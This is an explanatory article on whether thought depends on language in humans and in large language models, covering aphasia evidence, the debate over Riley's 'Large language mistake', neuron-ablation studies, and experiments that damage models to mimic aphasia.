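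S.A. and P.R. also took part in the research for *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 and P.R. named 2. The researchers used a test without words to assess the two men's understanding of events. The language network was active in healthy people during this kind of task, but the men's results led the researchers to conclude that the task does not require it.

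Fedorenko and colleagues list other people with severe aphasia who could reason logically, plan, find their way around and infer what someone else believed. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, add playing chess to these abilities. They also describe the reverse pattern in people with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, who can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. The loss shows even when the test uses pictures.

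### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues used this evidence to separate two abilities that people often confuse in language models. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. It includes agreement, as in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and exceptions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" comes before a plural. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

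Confusing language with thought leads to opposite mistakes. Someone may assume that a model must think well because it writes well, or dismiss it as a theory of human language because it is bad at arithmetic, although the human language network can't do arithmetic either.

In the April 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human-level formal competence, at least in English, but patchy functional competence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was poor at adding three-digit ones, and GPT-4 had similar trouble with larger numbers. Models also lost track of situations, producing text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some had passed tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but scored below chance when researchers changed the stories slightly, for instance by telling a character where a hidden object was.

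These were claims about the models of the time. Mahowald and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to argue "that functional linguistic competence is out of reach" for models trained on language. They reasoned that people put much of what they know into words, so a model could learn a good deal of it from text. But they expected a model with both kinds of competence to need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for each. Engineers could build the parts separately and connect them, or the parts could form by themselves during training.

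### Riley's essay

The best-known public version of the argument is "Large language mistake", an essay by Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, which The Verge published in November 2025. According to Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, Riley wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language" and that there is little reason to expect better modelling of language to produce intelligence equal to ours. The headline of Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* is stronger than Riley's own claim.

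The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In the human brain, thinking is largely separate from language.
2. Developers make language models by training them to predict text.
3. A network trained to predict text learns only language, the part that the language network handles in people.
4. Therefore, however good these models become at language, they will not think as well as people do.

A Michigan judge soon cited the essay when imposing sanctions over a filing prepared with ChatGPT, according to The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition*. The filing named real cases but misstated their facts. The judge hardly needed neuroscience to reach this decision, because a lawyer has to check a filing no matter who or what drafted it.

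### Whether people can think without language

The evidence that adults can do some kinds of thinking without grammar is strong, but it comes from a small number of patients, and other patients do worse. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review, describes work by Baldo and colleagues with larger groups of stroke patients. The patients' naming and comprehension scores correlated with their scores on two nonverbal tests, sorting cards under changing rules and completing visual patterns. Patients with aphasia had particular trouble with patterns that required reasoning about relations. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that people with global aphasia, which affects both speech and comprehension, usually have the most severe problems with numbers.

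The evidence from the three men still holds despite these correlations. A large stroke can damage both language and reasoning simply because the brain areas involved are close together. But one person who can divide without understanding sentences is enough to show that division doesn't need sentence grammar.

But the men may have had more language than their diagnosis suggests. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that patients who mainly lack grammar are a poor test, because they may still be able to talk to themselves silently. It recommends studying people who also fail at matching single words to pictures, and reports that such people reason badly. Varley's patients had only mild problems with words by that standard, since each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words correctly. Their results show that people can do arithmetic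 without grammar, but are weaker evidence on whether they can do it without words.

All three had also learned mathematics before they lost their language. The Psychologist noted at the time that children might still need language to learn mathematics. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same objection to Mahowald and colleagues, that two abilities can use different brain areas in an adult without having developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues themselves mention some evidence that language helps other abilities develop. They note that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and that children who get access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people.

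Some critics reject the separation of language from thought more broadly. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that he thought Fedorenko and her colleagues were going too far, and Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts. The separation seems to hold well enough for grammar and arithmetic in adults, but it is much less certain for words, other kinds of thought, and children. If language does help children learn to think, Riley's argument is weaker, because it would be less surprising for a machine to learn some reasoning from language too.

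### What predicting text can teach

Developers do train these models to predict text, but for mathematics and programming they also use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of probable text. Mahowald and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that functional skills often depended on such extra training, while formal skills appeared without it.

The third step, from predicting text to learning only language, is the weakest. According to beSpacific's *Large language mistake*, Riley describes chatbots as finding correlations between words, and says that "at their core they really are models of language". That describes the task the network was trained on, but not what it had to learn to do the task well.

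Web pages contain many subtractions like "132 − 129 = 3", and there are 810,000 possible subtractions with two three-digit numbers. A network can memorize the answers in its training text, but to predict the others it has to subtract or do something that gives the same result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the last pages of a detective novel. Predicting the next word there may take logic to narrow down the suspects, some understanding of motives, and enough physics to tell whether a bullet could have come through the window.

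Riley compares language models to the wrong part of the brain. People use more than the brain's language network to write something like a detective novel. Models learn from text that whole brains produced, so imitating whatever else those brains were doing would help a model predict it. A model may not learn to do this, and some of what people do leaves little trace in text. But the fact that language has its own areas in the brain doesn't show how much a model will learn to imitate.

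*Language and Thought* (2025) makes a similar case from philosophy. It treats language models as evidence that a system can acquire strong powers of inference through language alone, but warns against concluding that people do the same. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), models even learn some abilities that researchers had considered prerequisites for language, such as inferring what a speaker means. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a Substack reply to Riley, also disputes his use of the neuroscience.

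### Language units inside models

Researchers can check what a network has learned by looking for parts that handle language and parts that handle something else. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, did this with a method neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. A "unit" in their study is one number in a layer's output vector. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units. The team called the top 1% of units, those whose activity differed most between sentences and made-up words, the model's language units.

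Then they disabled these units and asked five of the models to continue "The quick brown fox". The intact models all wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence correctly when the team disabled the same number of random units instead. Across ten models, disabling 0.125% of the units, about 160 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, caused a large drop on tests of grammar and general language understanding (0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units).

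The team also adapted the brain-imaging tests for the multiple demand and theory of mind networks. Only three of ten models had units that mattered especially for hard mathematics, and only four had units that mattered especially for reasoning about beliefs. All these models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and the team used a single benchmark for each ability.

The comparison with people with aphasia also has an important limit, because a model that has lost its language units can't understand a question and so fails at every task given in words. Varley could give her patients sums in digits and explain some instructions with gestures. A closer match to the patients would be a model that also takes images. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, AlKhamissi asks whether such a model would still recognize objects or do mathematics after losing its language units.

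Han and colleagues got a much clearer separation in 2026 with another method. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each problem came with a near-identical twin that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they calculated

score = (activity on the original − activity on the twin) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

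If a neuron's activity is 3 for one sum and 1 for the other, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the model's preference for the right answer, the neuron scores 0.4. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, set their activity to what it would have been for the twin problem, and measured how much worse the model did on other tasks.

| Neurons altered | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
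|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After the researchers altered the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. After they altered the neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for each kind of reasoning.

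The two teams probably disabled different things, which would explain why this result seems to contradict AlKhamissi's, in which disabling the language units made the model fail at everything. Units that respond more to sentences than to gibberish include whatever the model uses to process a sentence at all, whereas neurons that decide between "is" and "are" matter only for details of grammar. An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), looked for the same division and found some separation, according to Han and colleagues.

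The evidence does not show that these models contain the brain's networks. Han and colleagues admit that many of their tasks have never been tested in a scanner, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks by informed guesswork. Separate neurons for arithmetic also may not do arithmetic the way people do. But according to Riley's third step, the network should contain nothing besides language, and these neurons are hard to describe as language because they affect whether the answer to a sum is right and have little effect on grammar.

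### Abilities that outgrow the language network

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from models during training. The team studied eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using 34 saved copies of each model from before training to about 300 billion tokens. They measured how well 128 language units from each copy predicted activity in the human language network, using five sets of brain recordings. They also tested the models on two benchmarks of formal competence and on six of functional competence, which covered science questions, common sense, and physical and social reasoning.

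The match with the brain hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training, and stayed level or fell after that. Formal competence levelled off at about the same time, after roughly 4 billion tokens. Functional competence started later and was still growing long after the match with the brain had stopped improving. (The team left the three smallest models out of this comparison because they seldom beat chance on the functional tests.)

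The models kept getting better at these functional tests with the same training task and the same kind of text. If predicting text taught a model only what the brain's language network does, most of that training should not have improved its scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole stories or topics when they tested the match with the brain, which avoids the leak that inflated some earlier brain scores. But their main comparison was with the language network, and they left the brain's reasoning networks to future work, so this study doesn't show whether the later abilities resemble activity there.

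The Pythia models were weak reasoners by later standards. The proofs of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how far such abilities can go, and they are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that better language models will only ever be better at language.

### What is left of the argument

A better argument for limits on language models is based on what text leaves out, and doesn't depend on where language sits in the brain. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people seldom write down what everyone knows, because they write about what is new or unusual. Some skills, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg, are difficult to put into words. A network in its first stage of training also can't try things for itself, as a child can by dropping a cup to see whether it breaks. It gets only the results that people wrote down.

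LeCun's 2026 case for world models is a view of this kind. McGilchrist goes further and holds that intelligence must be embodied. Mahowald and colleagues leave open how much contact with the world a model needs beyond text.

In Han and colleagues' tests, the models averaged 81% on physical reasoning and 85% on language, so they had learned a fair amount of everyday physics. But the researchers described the objects and scenes in words, which is where a model trained on text should do best. A proper test of the argument could have two models control robots on the same physical tasks, one trained only on text and the other also trained on video and its own actions, and see whether training the first on more text closes the gap. Models that run programs and learn from the results already have a limited way of trying things out, so the argument is weaker for software than for cooking.

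According to Slashdot, Riley's essay also argues that people create new knowledge when they become dissatisfied with their metaphors. A model that proves a famous conjecture has found something new, but people had already posed the question and agreed on what would count as an answer. It is harder to know whether a model would give up a whole way of looking at a subject and propose a better one. One could test this by training a model only on text from before 1905 and seeing whether it comes up with relativity, although there may not be enough such text to train a good model.

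## Aphasia and lesion experiments on models

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily, with normal rhythm and mostly correct grammar, but much of what they say makes no sense, and they have trouble understanding others. A language model that fluently states something false can seem similar. Some researchers have explored this resemblance by comparing activity inside undamaged models with patients' brain scans. Others deliberately damage a model and check whether its language breaks down as a person's does after a stroke.

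### Comparing working models with patients' brains

Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, used fMRI scans of people at rest. Of those with aphasia, 130 had Broca's aphasia, which makes speech effortful and strips out much of the grammar, 52 had anomic aphasia, which mainly affects finding words, 46 had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects repeating what one hears, and 6 had Wernicke's aphasia. The team called the first two types expressive and the last two receptive. The comparison groups were 15 people who had had a stroke but no aphasia and 63 who had not had a stroke.

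The team divided the cortex into nine networks and marked each one as active (+1) or inactive (−1) in every picture from the scanner, which allows 2⁹, or 512, patterns. They then gave each pattern an "energy":

*E* = −Σ *h*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ − ½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ

Here *σ*ᵢ is the state of network *i*, *h*ᵢ is its general tendency to be active, and *J*ᵢⱼ is the tendency of networks *i* and *j* to be in the same state. A program adjusts *h* and *J* until the formula reproduces the averages in the scans. The probability of a pattern is proportional to *e*^(−*E*), so frequent patterns have low energy.

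The 512 patterns can be treated as a landscape in which height is energy and the most stable patterns lie at the bottoms of valleys. Two patterns are neighbours if they differ in only one network. A program takes a walk of 100,000 steps through this landscape. At each step it picks a neighbour at random, always moves there if it is lower, and otherwise moves with a probability of *e*^(−climb), which is 37% for a climb of one unit and 5% for a climb of three. The walk therefore stays longer in deep valleys. The team measured how long the walk stayed in each valley (the dwelling time) and how often it crossed from one valley to another (the transition frequency).

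They measured how unequal these numbers were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all the values are the same and close to 1 when one value is far larger than all the others. For example, it is 0 for a walk with 10 steps in each of four valleys, and about 0.68 for a walk with 37 steps in one valley and one step in each of the other three.

Patients with expressive aphasia had more equal dwelling times than stroke patients without aphasia, and those with receptive aphasia had more unequal transition frequencies. In Broca's aphasia, more equal dwelling times correlated with less fluent speech (*r* = 0.56), and in receptive aphasia, more unequal transition frequencies correlated with worse comprehension (*r* = −0.53).

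The team applied the same method to Google's ALBERT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama-3.1 and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese variant of Llama. They sorted the units of each model into nine clusters to stand in for the nine brain networks. Both coefficients were higher in the models than in people without aphasia or with expressive aphasia. The models' coefficients did not clearly differ from those in receptive aphasia, so Watanabe and colleagues concluded that the models process information similarly to the brains of people with receptive aphasia.

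### Why the match with receptive aphasia is weak evidence

The conclusion depends partly on tests that found no difference. For example, GPT-2's dwelling times did not differ significantly from those in Wernicke's aphasia (*t* = 1.5), but the comparison included only six patients with Wernicke's aphasia, too few to detect any but large differences. To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Most of the receptive group also had conduction aphasia, which usually leaves people able to understand speech fairly well.

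The models also had deeper valleys than the human brains, so they may just lie at the far end of a scale, with receptive aphasia the closest human condition. That closeness would not mean that the models have a form of aphasia.

Some of the model activity came from very unusual conditions. ALBERT, which doesn't write text, applies the same layer repeatedly, normally 24 times in the version the team used. They applied it 200,000 times and analysed steps 10,000 to 60,000. They also made Llama-3.1 continue to 16,384 tokens even when it produced the end-of-text marker. A model forced to continue like this may start to repeat itself, and repetition alone could produce long stays in a few valleys.

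A baseline would have helped with all of this. The paper's main text compares the models only with brains, and not with an untrained network or one trained on something other than language, such as images. If a transformer with random weights had equally high coefficients, the result would have nothing to do with language, let alone aphasia. This is a realistic worry, since untrained networks also got brain scores from little more than the position and length of sentences.

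Watanabe's team also acknowledge that some of the patient groups were small and that larger models need testing. They accept that false statements by models may have a different cause, since errors in the training data seem to contribute to them, while aphasia comes from damage to connections that once worked. The language differs too, since speech in Wernicke's aphasia tends to be less coherent and less complex than normal speech, whereas GPT-4 can make people's essays more coherent.

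The publicity for the study was less careful. The University of Tokyo's press release, *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025), states that signals in the models "closely matched" some brain signals in certain types of aphasia. It uses ChatGPT as its main example, although the team did not test ChatGPT. It quotes Watanabe as saying, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," but he then suggests that chatbots may be locked into a rigid internal pattern that limits how flexibly they use what they know. The study gives no direct support for this, because the team did not measure how often any of the models said something false. Later headlines, such as Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Mirror a Human Brain Disorder*, leave out everything that makes the result uncertain.

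### How lesion arguments work

Damaging a model gives better evidence than comparing activity, because researchers know exactly what they changed. The reasoning comes from studies of patients with brain damage. Suppose that after a stroke, someone can name objects but no longer speaks grammatically. The damaged area may be important for grammar, or grammar may just be harder than naming, so any damage affects it first. The second explanation becomes unlikely if another patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks grammatically but can't name objects. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. People with aphasia who can still reason and people with semantic dementia who can still talk are another example.

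In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind these arguments. Healthy people must share the same basic mental organization, or findings from one patient would not apply to anyone else. Damage must also remove part of the system without adding anything new. If the brain has developed a new way of doing the task since the stroke, the patient's behaviour no longer reflects the normal system with one part missing.

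Language models meet these conditions better than brains in some ways. Researchers can make identical copies of a model and damage exactly the same weights in each. The remaining weights stay as they were, whereas a stroke patient may have had years to adapt. But two different models may not have the same organization. Also, when researchers set part of a network to zero, the later layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training. Strange output may come as much from these unfamiliar numbers as from the loss of the part's normal function.

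In one of the first experiments of this kind, *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a small network to turn written words into meanings and then damaged it. The damaged network made the errors typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage in which a person may read "river" as "ocean". It confused words that were similar in meaning, in appearance or in both. Damage to almost any part of the network produced this pattern, so the errors could not be used to locate the damage. A follow-up, *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), showed that damage can produce opposite deficits, known as a double dissociation, even when a network has no separate module for each ability. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that a system isn't uniform, but it does not prove that the system has two separate parts.

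### Damaging expert modules

Researchers now do similar experiments with language models. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OLMoE, a model whose 16 layers each contain 64 small networks called experts. For each token, the model uses only eight experts in each layer. The team wanted to know whether some experts specialize in grammar and others in meaning, and whether damaging them causes problems like those in Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia.

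The researchers damaged one expert at a time by replacing its weights with random numbers. For 1,020 of the 1,024 experts, the damage lowered the model's score on a grammar test, usually very slightly. For 551 of them, it lowered the score on a test of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. The same expert, in the first layer, mattered most for both tests. Grammar in this model seems to be spread very widely, contrary to what the comparison with a damaged grammar area would suggest.

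The team then excluded the most important experts that the two tests shared and damaged the rest in groups, starting with those that mattered most for one test. Damaging the top tenth of the grammar experts reduced accuracy from 75% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Damaging the top tenth of the meaning experts reduced the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's from 0.57 to 0.11.

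The comparison with patients used interview questions from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. One question was how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A person with Broca's aphasia had answered, in part, "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with damaged grammar experts wrote "make of a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Both answers are ungrammatical and repetitive, but the patient named the right ingredients in short fragments, as people with Broca's aphasia often do, while the model kept repeating an unnecessary adjective.

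*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, replaced these impressions with a clinical test. The researchers adapted the Western Aphasia Battery for text and calculated its overall score, the Aphasia Quotient. Clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8, and the undamaged models scored only slightly higher, between 94.0 and 94.8. To choose what to damage, the researchers trained copies of the models on the speech of patients with each type of aphasia and noted which parts contributed most to the training. Damaging the top 2% of parts lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random parts.

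This result shows that the researchers found parts that matter, but the Aphasia Quotient measures severity and doesn't distinguish Broca's aphasia from Wernicke's. In the version of the model without experts, both kinds of damage led to similarly low scores. Evidence that the types differ comes mostly from sample answers. For example, when asked "How are you today?", the expert model with Broca-type damage replied "Yes". The study also reports that a classifier recognized the intended type of aphasia in 80–95% of outputs, but those outputs came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged models.

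The types of aphasia that are easy to produce in a model may also not resemble the human disorders. In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) had a damaged Chinese model describe a picture and compared its words with descriptions by 51 patients. Global aphasia, the most severe type, was the easiest to imitate, and Broca's aphasia was the hardest. In people, global aphasia usually follows a large lesion, but Wang and Li produced it by damaging 1% of the weights in only three of the model's 224 parts. The model's "global aphasia" consisted of strings such as "t-000}", probably because the damage affected weights that encode Chinese characters, and patients have nothing comparable.

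### Counting symptoms

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, argue that labels such as "Broca-like" are too broad. Patients with the same diagnosis differ a great deal, so a model can match the label in one respect without resembling any actual patient in other respects. The researchers instead scored individual symptoms, using the same list for people and models.

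The researchers tested five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each test, they set a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights to zero in one of a layer's seven tables of weights (four for attention, three for the network of neurons that follows it). The damaged models responded to 20 prompts for tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase, and produced 112,426 outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each output for symptoms, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

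| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Stuck in a repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Every symptom on the list appeared in the models, but in very different proportions than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had scored by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the description of a classic syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

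Part of the repetition arose because the team always took the most probable next token, which is known to encourage loops. When they sampled tokens at random in a smaller test, the amount of repetition changed. The method of choosing tokens can't easily explain why the models rarely had trouble finding words. People with aphasia often know what they want to say but can't find the word, so they pause, talk around it or say "thing". A damaged model always produces a next token, and nothing in its design makes it stop to search.

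Roll and colleagues did find that damage in different places has different effects. Damage to early layers mostly caused problems with grammar and meaning. Damage a little past the middle caused more problems resembling false starts and mispronunciations, and damage in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. The mixture of symptoms also differed slightly between damage to the attention weights and damage to the artificial neurons. When Roll's team searched for lesions whose symptoms resembled one type of aphasia more than others, they could find them, which may explain the results of Wang's team.

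The researchers conclude that the syndromes of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and would not appear in just any damaged language system. That seems right for models of this size. This negative result is also useful for neuroscience, because a syndrome that appeared in every damaged language system would have revealed little about the brain. The results depend heavily on Gemini's scoring, though. When the researchers repeated the scoring with another model, the broad results held but those for individual symptoms changed.

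### Matching individual patients

Other researchers have tried to match individual patients. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (July 2026), Yang, Guan and colleagues used results from 278 patients who took the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which people name 175 pictures. Clinicians sort the answers into seven categories: correct, related in meaning, similar in sound, both, neither, an invented word, or no answer.

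Their model was LLaVA 1.6, an open model from early 2024 that accepts images and has 40 layers in its language component. They left the image-processing component alone and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise gave 4,000 settings. They ran each setting 50 times with different random numbers. The damaged model called peas "corn", a pen "Pencil" and a tractor "sassd".

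For each patient, the team looked for a setting that produced about as many answers in each category as the patient gave. They counted a category as matched if the difference was no larger than one might expect if the patient took the test twice. They matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of the patients and all seven for 79.5%. They suggest that damaged models could one day serve as "digital twins" for choosing a patient's therapy.

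These percentages are hard to interpret because the search was so large. If an arbitrary set of answers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given patient, the chance of at least one match in 4,000 independent tries would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 98%. The team also took the best of 50 random runs, for up to 200,000 tries per patient. When they instead used the typical result of each patient's best setting over the 50 runs, matches in all seven categories fell from 79.5% to 37.4%, and matches in at least six fell from 97.8% to 55.8%.

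The team compared their results with a baseline only in a much smaller search. They drew five of the model's settings at random and checked whether any of them matched a patient in at least six categories. At least one did for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for five artificial sets of answers with similar totals in each category. The model therefore has some advantage over made-up numbers, but this advantage disappeared at five matched categories (62.7% against 63.4%). The paper also describes the artificial answers inconsistently. In the main text they ignore the relationships between categories, but in the supplement they preserve them. Most importantly, nobody searched through 200,000 artificial sets of answers for the best match, which is the comparison needed to judge the 79.5% figure.

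The kind of damage also matters. In an earlier phase with 81 patients, adding noise matched all seven categories for 36.5%, while setting weights to zero did so for 6.7%. The team chose noise partly because it matched patients better, which is reasonable for building a tool but means the method had already been fitted to the result it was supposed to test.

A fairer test would use half of the pictures to choose each patient's setting and the other half to check predictions of the patient's answers. If the damaged model could also predict which therapy helps, it would be useful whether or not it works like a brain. Yang and colleagues say that matching a patient's errors doesn't show that the damage in the model is equivalent to that in the brain.

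The model rarely made an error that is common in patients, who often say a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". This error accounted for about 38% of answers in the patients who made it most. In the model it never exceeded 8.4%, even when the team averaged over runs that damaged the most susceptible layer.

### Predicting where the likeness will fail

In November, the same group based a prediction on this failure. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) starts from a common theory that people name a picture in two stages. They first choose a word by its meaning, from competitors such as "cat" and "dog", and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA does something similar to the first stage, since related words compete for a high probability, but it writes tokens and never has to assemble sounds. The group therefore predicted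 that damaging the model would reproduce patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound.

In November, the researchers also asked a harder question than in July, which was whether patients and the model made the same kind of error on the same pictures. Two people can each make ten errors of the same kind on completely different pictures. The researchers used 165,375 answers from 88 patients and about 37 million from the damaged model. For each category of answer, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often they led to it, and correlated the patients' ranking with the model's.

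| Answer | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound | Match | 0.41 |
| Word related in meaning ("dog" for "cat") | Match | 0.32 |
| No answer | Left open | 0.42 |
| Invented word that sounds similar | Left open | 0.35 |
| Real word that sounds similar ("mat" for "cat") | No match | 0.11 |
| Invented word that does not sound similar | No match | 0.08 |

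The first six correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not, so all six definite predictions came true.

This is better evidence than a likeness alone, because many things can cause a likeness. Almost anyone finds a stethoscope hard to name, partly because people seldom talk about stethoscopes, so a damaged model and a patient would both fail to name one even if they had nothing else in common. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the two should agree on every kind of error, and if the measurements were too noisy to detect anything, they should agree on none. Only a more specific explanation predicts agreement on four categories and disagreement on two. Someone who knew that agreement would fail in two of the six categories, but not which two, would have had a 1 in 15 chance of guessing the right pair.

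The prediction also came from a known difference between the model and the brain, so the group used what Hesse calls the negative analogy as well as the positive one. Most people who compare models with patients mention the differences only as a caveat at the end. This group used a difference to help make its prediction, and the comparison could have failed on the sound errors as well as on the others.

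The result is still weaker than the paper suggests. The group calls its predictions "pre-registered in logic", which is not the same as registering them publicly before looking at the data. The group had known since July that the model seldom produced similar-sounding words, although it had not yet checked whether the model did so on the same pictures as patients. The two categories the group left open can't count as successes either. The theory assigns similar-sounding invented words to the second stage, so a low correlation would also have fitted the explanation.

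The difference between the two groups of errors is less certain than the table suggests, because the plausible ranges of their correlations overlap. The range is −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding real words and 0.17 to 0.46 for words related in meaning. When the researchers damaged only layer 19, the correlation for similar-sounding words rose to 0.27. They report almost identical results in all 50 runs, which shows that the model's behaviour is stable. But every run used the same patients and pictures, so the agreement doesn't show that another group of patients would give the same correlations.

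Yang and colleagues' premise in November, that such models have no process for encoding sound, is also questionable. In July, the group found that the damaged model readily produced invented words that sound like the target, and wrote that the mismatch with patients did not reflect "an absence of phonemic structure". Models learn a good deal about sound from spelling and from texts about pronunciation, and they can write rhymes. The July explanation, that the model doesn't look up real words by their sound, is more cautious and fits the data equally well.

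As a good next test, the group proposes giving a model a component trained on speech and checking whether its similar-sounding errors then match those of patients. If they did, the difficulty of the pictures could not easily explain the result. The group also tested four smaller models, but reported only the correlation for correct answers, which was between 0.21 and 0.27. It is not yet known whether other models show the same split between meaning and sound.

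### Misleading lesions and parts that compensate

Even when damaging a part has a clear effect, that effect can mislead researchers about what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this by simulating an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing any one of a few others stopped only one game, which could have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

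A transistor whose removal breaks only one game helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the other games don't need. It is easy to mistake such a transistor for one dedicated to that game, and to make the same mistake with a language model. If damaging an expert ruins a model's performance on a grammar test but not on a meaning test, the expert may handle grammar, or it may do something more basic that only the grammar test needs. Testing many tasks, as Han and colleagues did when they looked for separate language and reasoning neurons, reduces this risk but can't remove it. To find out what a part does, researchers also have to study it while the system is working normally.

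A lesion can also cause no symptoms because other parts take over the damaged part's job. In a model with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after damaging any single layer, only after damaging several together. Each layer may still be useful, because when one layer's contribution is missing, later layers may still have enough information or may add more than usual. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer partly made up for it, which they called the Hydra effect. This compensation happened immediately and without any training, so Caramazza's assumption that damage only takes something away can fail even in a network with fixed weights.

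Models can recover further with training, although not as patients do. After damaging OLMoE, Wang's team left the damaged experts unchanged and trained the others on everyday conversations. Grammar accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, regaining 44% of what the model had lost. The score for judging similar meanings regained only about a quarter of its loss. When the team trained the model on examples from the tests themselves, it did better than before the damage, scoring 99% on grammar. It would be astonishing for a patient to do better after a stroke than before it. The model had probably just learned the test, and giving an undamaged copy the same training would have shown how much of the improvement was recovery.

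## Clinical labels for model errors

Almost everyone who writes about language models uses the clinical word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, though few people outside research call a model aphasic. In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first a favourable word. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces", from 2000, described a program designed to sharpen small, blurred pictures of faces by inventing detail based on what it had learned from other faces. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that machine learning researchers have used the word for filling in unsupported details both on purpose and by mistake, but people discussing language models almost always mean the mistake.

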